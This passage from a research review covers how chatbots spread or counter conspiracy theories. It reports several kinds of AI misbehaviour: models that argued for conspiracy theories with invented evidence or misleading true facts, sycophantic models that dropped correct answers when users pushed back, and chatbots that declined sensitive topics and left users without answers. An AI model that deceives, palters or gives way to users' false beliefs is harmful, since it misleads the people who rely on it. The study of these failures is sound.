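| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 11.8% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8% | 4.5% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, accurate claims only | 5.9% | 4.0% | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The constraint cut the effect of bunking by about two thirds and had no detectable effect on debunking. It worked partly because the model did not argue for the theory as instructed in 14.8% of the bunking conversations. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it had begun to list accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Since belief rose by 4.6 points on average overall, it must have risen by about 8 points in the remaining conversations, compared with about 12 without the constraint. So roughly 3 points of the 7-point reduction came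 from conversations in which the model did not promote the theory, and 4 came from weaker persuasion in the others.

A rise of 8 points is still considerable for a model that made few false claims. Costello and colleagues attribute it to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, US intelligence agencies warned in the summer of 2001 that al-Qaeda wanted to attack the United States. A model can mention this and leave out that the warnings did not reveal the plan or the date, and a fact-checker would still have to rate the sentence as true.

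Accuracy also made little difference to persuasion in the first two experiments. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points, almost as much as in the whole group. It is therefore unclear why the instruction to be accurate made the model less persuasive even when it did argue for the theory. Perhaps the instruction also made the model hedge more and mention evidence for the other side.

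The comparison has a weakness, because the researchers ran the third experiment separately and did not randomly assign people to the constrained or unconstrained model. The participants were also younger, averaging 48 years old instead of 59. But debunking worked about equally well in all three experiments, so differences between the samples probably don't explain why only bunking became weaker.

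The constraint is useful to a company that wants to keep its public chatbot from misleading people, but it offers no protection against a propagandist who writes the chatbot's instructions, because he can leave the constraint out.

### One newer model mostly refused

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked with one of four newer models, chosen at random. The models had their normal safeguards, but the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to argue for the theory.

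| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly declined in 15.6%. As a result, belief fell among the people it was supposed to convince. The model still promoted the theory in about one conversation in five, so the statement in the paper's abstract that it "almost entirely refused" is slightly overstated.

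The other three models were more persuasive than GPT-4o had been, perhaps partly because they wrote about twice as much per conversation. Of the three, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini made the most and raised belief the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this agrees with Hackenburg's finding that telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

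A developer can build a capable model that usually resists such instructions, as GPT-5.2 did, but the other models' results show that this doesn't happen by default. Newer versions of any of these models may behave differently. A determined propagandist could also use a model without safeguards, like the one in the first experiment.

#### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, people also wrote social media posts without publishing them. Debunking had a clearer advantage over bunking in what people were willing to say in public. It had changed the share of people who would probably publish a post for or against the theory by more than 20 percentage points. After bunking, the share who would publish a supportive post rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither rise was quite statistically significant. There was no clear change with Gemini.

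The models had shifted private belief about equally in both directions, so belief alone cannot explain the gap. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing claims that may turn out to be false, because doing so can damage their reputation. If so, debunking bots might influence what circulates online more than bunking bots do, even when they are equally persuasive. But beliefs that people keep to themselves can still affect whether they vote or accept a vaccine.

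### What public chatbots answer

Most people who ask a chatbot about a conspiracy theory use one that has not been instructed to argue for or against it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of such chatbots. In mid-July 2026, NPR (the US public radio network) and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six popular chatbots with internet access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

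The questions covered 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies since December 2025. For each story, the researchers asked one neutral question about whether the event had happened and one that assumed it had. In one story, pro-Russian outlets blamed Ukrainians for Russia's shelling of a historic monastery in Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots pointed out that the premise was false.

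The chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time on average. This is a good result given NPR's strict standard, which required an answer to challenge the claim at the beginning, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and did not mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph.

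Chatbots also did better than ordinary search engines. It was more common for every relevant link on a search engine's first page to repeat a false story than for a chatbot to leave the story completely unchallenged. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's debunked fewer than half.

Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. The test is also small, and some of the stories, such as the one about the soldiers, are not about a secret plot.

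Results in English may not hold in other languages or for chatbots from other countries. In an audit described in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), ten Western chatbots failed to debunk false claims that favour China 24% of the time, and seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time. The Chinese chatbots did worse mainly because they often declined to discuss topics that are sensitive in Beijing, which doesn't spread the claim but leaves the person without an answer. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (2026), Lin and Blachez also found that leading chatbots repeated such claims more often in Mandarin (33%) than in English (24%).

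#### Old theories and new ones

In an earlier study, *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) tested seven chatbots specifically on conspiracy theories at the end of 2024 for the Queensland University of Technology (QUT). Companies have since replaced these models, so the study is mainly useful for showing which kinds of theory caused problems. The researchers posed as "casually curious" users and asked between 5 and 15 questions about each of nine theories. Five were old, such as the claim that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, and four were only days, weeks or months old, such as the claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton.

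The chatbots usually called the theory a conspiracy theory and countered it with facts. They did so slightly more often when the question assumed the theory was true (78%) than when it was neutral (73%). They pushed back hardest against racist and antisemitic theories. They were much less firm about the Kennedy assassination, where they often presented the official account and its rivals as if the evidence for each were equal.

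Grok's "Fun Mode" performed worst. It joked about serious topics and directed users to websites that promote September 11 conspiracy theories. It also offered to make pictures of conspiratorial scenes, according to QUT. Google's Gemini, by contrast, gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, mostly about politics.

FitzGerald and colleagues concluded that companies add safeguards to their chatbots topic by topic, which cannot keep up with new theories. They recommend training chatbots to recognise conspiratorial ways of asking questions, whatever the subject. This would cover new theories, but a chatbot that resisted every allegation of a plot would also dismiss the true ones. Some of the cautious answers about the Kennedy assassination may have been fair, since the researchers write that genuine questions about it remain open.

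Newer evidence from Google's AI summaries also suggests that recent theories are harder to handle. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, by Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, compared searches about two theories in January 2026. One was the decades-old theory about chemicals sprayed from aircraft, and the other was about "15-minute cities", a planning idea to keep shops and services close to people's homes, which believers see as a cover for surveillance and control. For 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the summaries presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

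Most of the summaries rejected the theories when the search terms suggested that the user believed them. But they often labeled the theory misinformation without explaining why. In the antisemitism study by Rabb and colleagues, such a label was far less effective than a conversation with evidence.

### Agreement with users' false beliefs

Single-question tests cannot show how a chatbot responds when a believer argues back. Developers train chatbots partly on what users like, and users tend to like agreement. As a result, chatbots tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy.

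The problem appears to be widespread among recent models. UN News' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports on a November 2026 study by UNESCO and University College London, in which researchers challenged 15 models on climate science questions that the models had answered correctly. The researchers first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, and finally presented made-up evidence. Every model backed down on some answers, and some ended up endorsing false claims, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main cause of climate change.

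About 80% of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. For example, if a model changed 20 of 100 correct answers, about 16 of them would have changed at the first objection. A believer therefore often needs no evidence or special skill to get a chatbot to agree, and just saying "I don't think that's right" can be enough.

The best models in the same study answered 88% to 96% of textbook questions correctly, but only 71% to 77% of questions about whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. Debunking a conspiracy in conversation depends on the second skill, because the model has to judge the evidence the believer presents.

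Older models differed greatly in how well they resisted repeated false claims. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which researchers repeated each of 100 false statements 50 times in a row. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed 3 of them the first time and 18 by the end. It affirmed the false statement in 12.3% of all its replies, compared with 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of the statements were as obviously false as "Cheese is green", so they were an easier test than a theory with elaborate arguments behind it.

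A chatbot's answers may also depend on what it knows about the user. *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), by the campaign group Global Witness, gave chatbots different information about the person asking. According to The Nerve, the answers varied widely, and users who had expressed doubts about vaccines and COVID-19 received climate denial. Grok described people attending the UN climate conference as "globalist parasites".

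#### The cost of a warm manner

Training a chatbot to be friendly can make it agree with more false beliefs. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that the comparison covered more than 400,000 responses. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report that the warm models were also about 40% more likely to confirm a user's false belief, and that this tendency was strongest when the user sounded sad.

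Developers who train a debunking chatbot for extra warmth would risk its accuracy for a small benefit, since rapport added little or nothing to the fall in belief in *Just the Facts*. Asking an ordinary model to be polite is a much milder change than retraining it, and the debunking trials give no sign that politeness made the models abandon their arguments.

#### How agreement can mislead a careful person

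A chatbot that agrees with its user can do harm even if everything it says is true. Suppose somebody thinks a theory is 50% likely and mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot replies with a fact that is twice as likely to be true if the theory is right than if it is wrong. The odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1. The person comes back more suspicious and gets another such fact. After five replies, the odds are 32:1, or about 97% confidence. That confidence is justified if the chatbot picks its facts impartially. If it picks whatever suits the user, the five facts may be almost no evidence for the theory, because even a false theory has a few facts in its favour.

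*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models this process mathematically. In each round, the user expresses a leaning, and the chatbot replies either impartially or with a selected fact or an invented one that supports the leaning. In the model, even a user who updates perfectly on the evidence can become nearly certain of something false. This demonstrates a possible mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs with real chatbots.

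An experiment provides some evidence that ordinary chatbot replies have a similar effect. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule with the help of an AI. The default replies of a popular chatbot made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer. The task did not involve conspiracy theories, and people who already have strong views about one might react differently.

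### Whether people check the answer

People may be more likely to believe a chatbot's wrong answers when it writes in a conversational style. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania State University experiment in which 477 people tested what they thought was a new health assistant. The assistant gave wrong answers, including that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, and participants found them more credible when its style was more conversational.

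The researchers also tested ways to make people more careful. A small icon warning that the information might be wrong did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. Some participants had to click it to continue, but for others it was optional, and those who chose to check may already have been more doubtful. Nearly half of the people who had a choice clicked the button, which was right beside the answer. Fewer would probably check if they had to open another page and search, especially when the chatbot has just told them what they already suspected.
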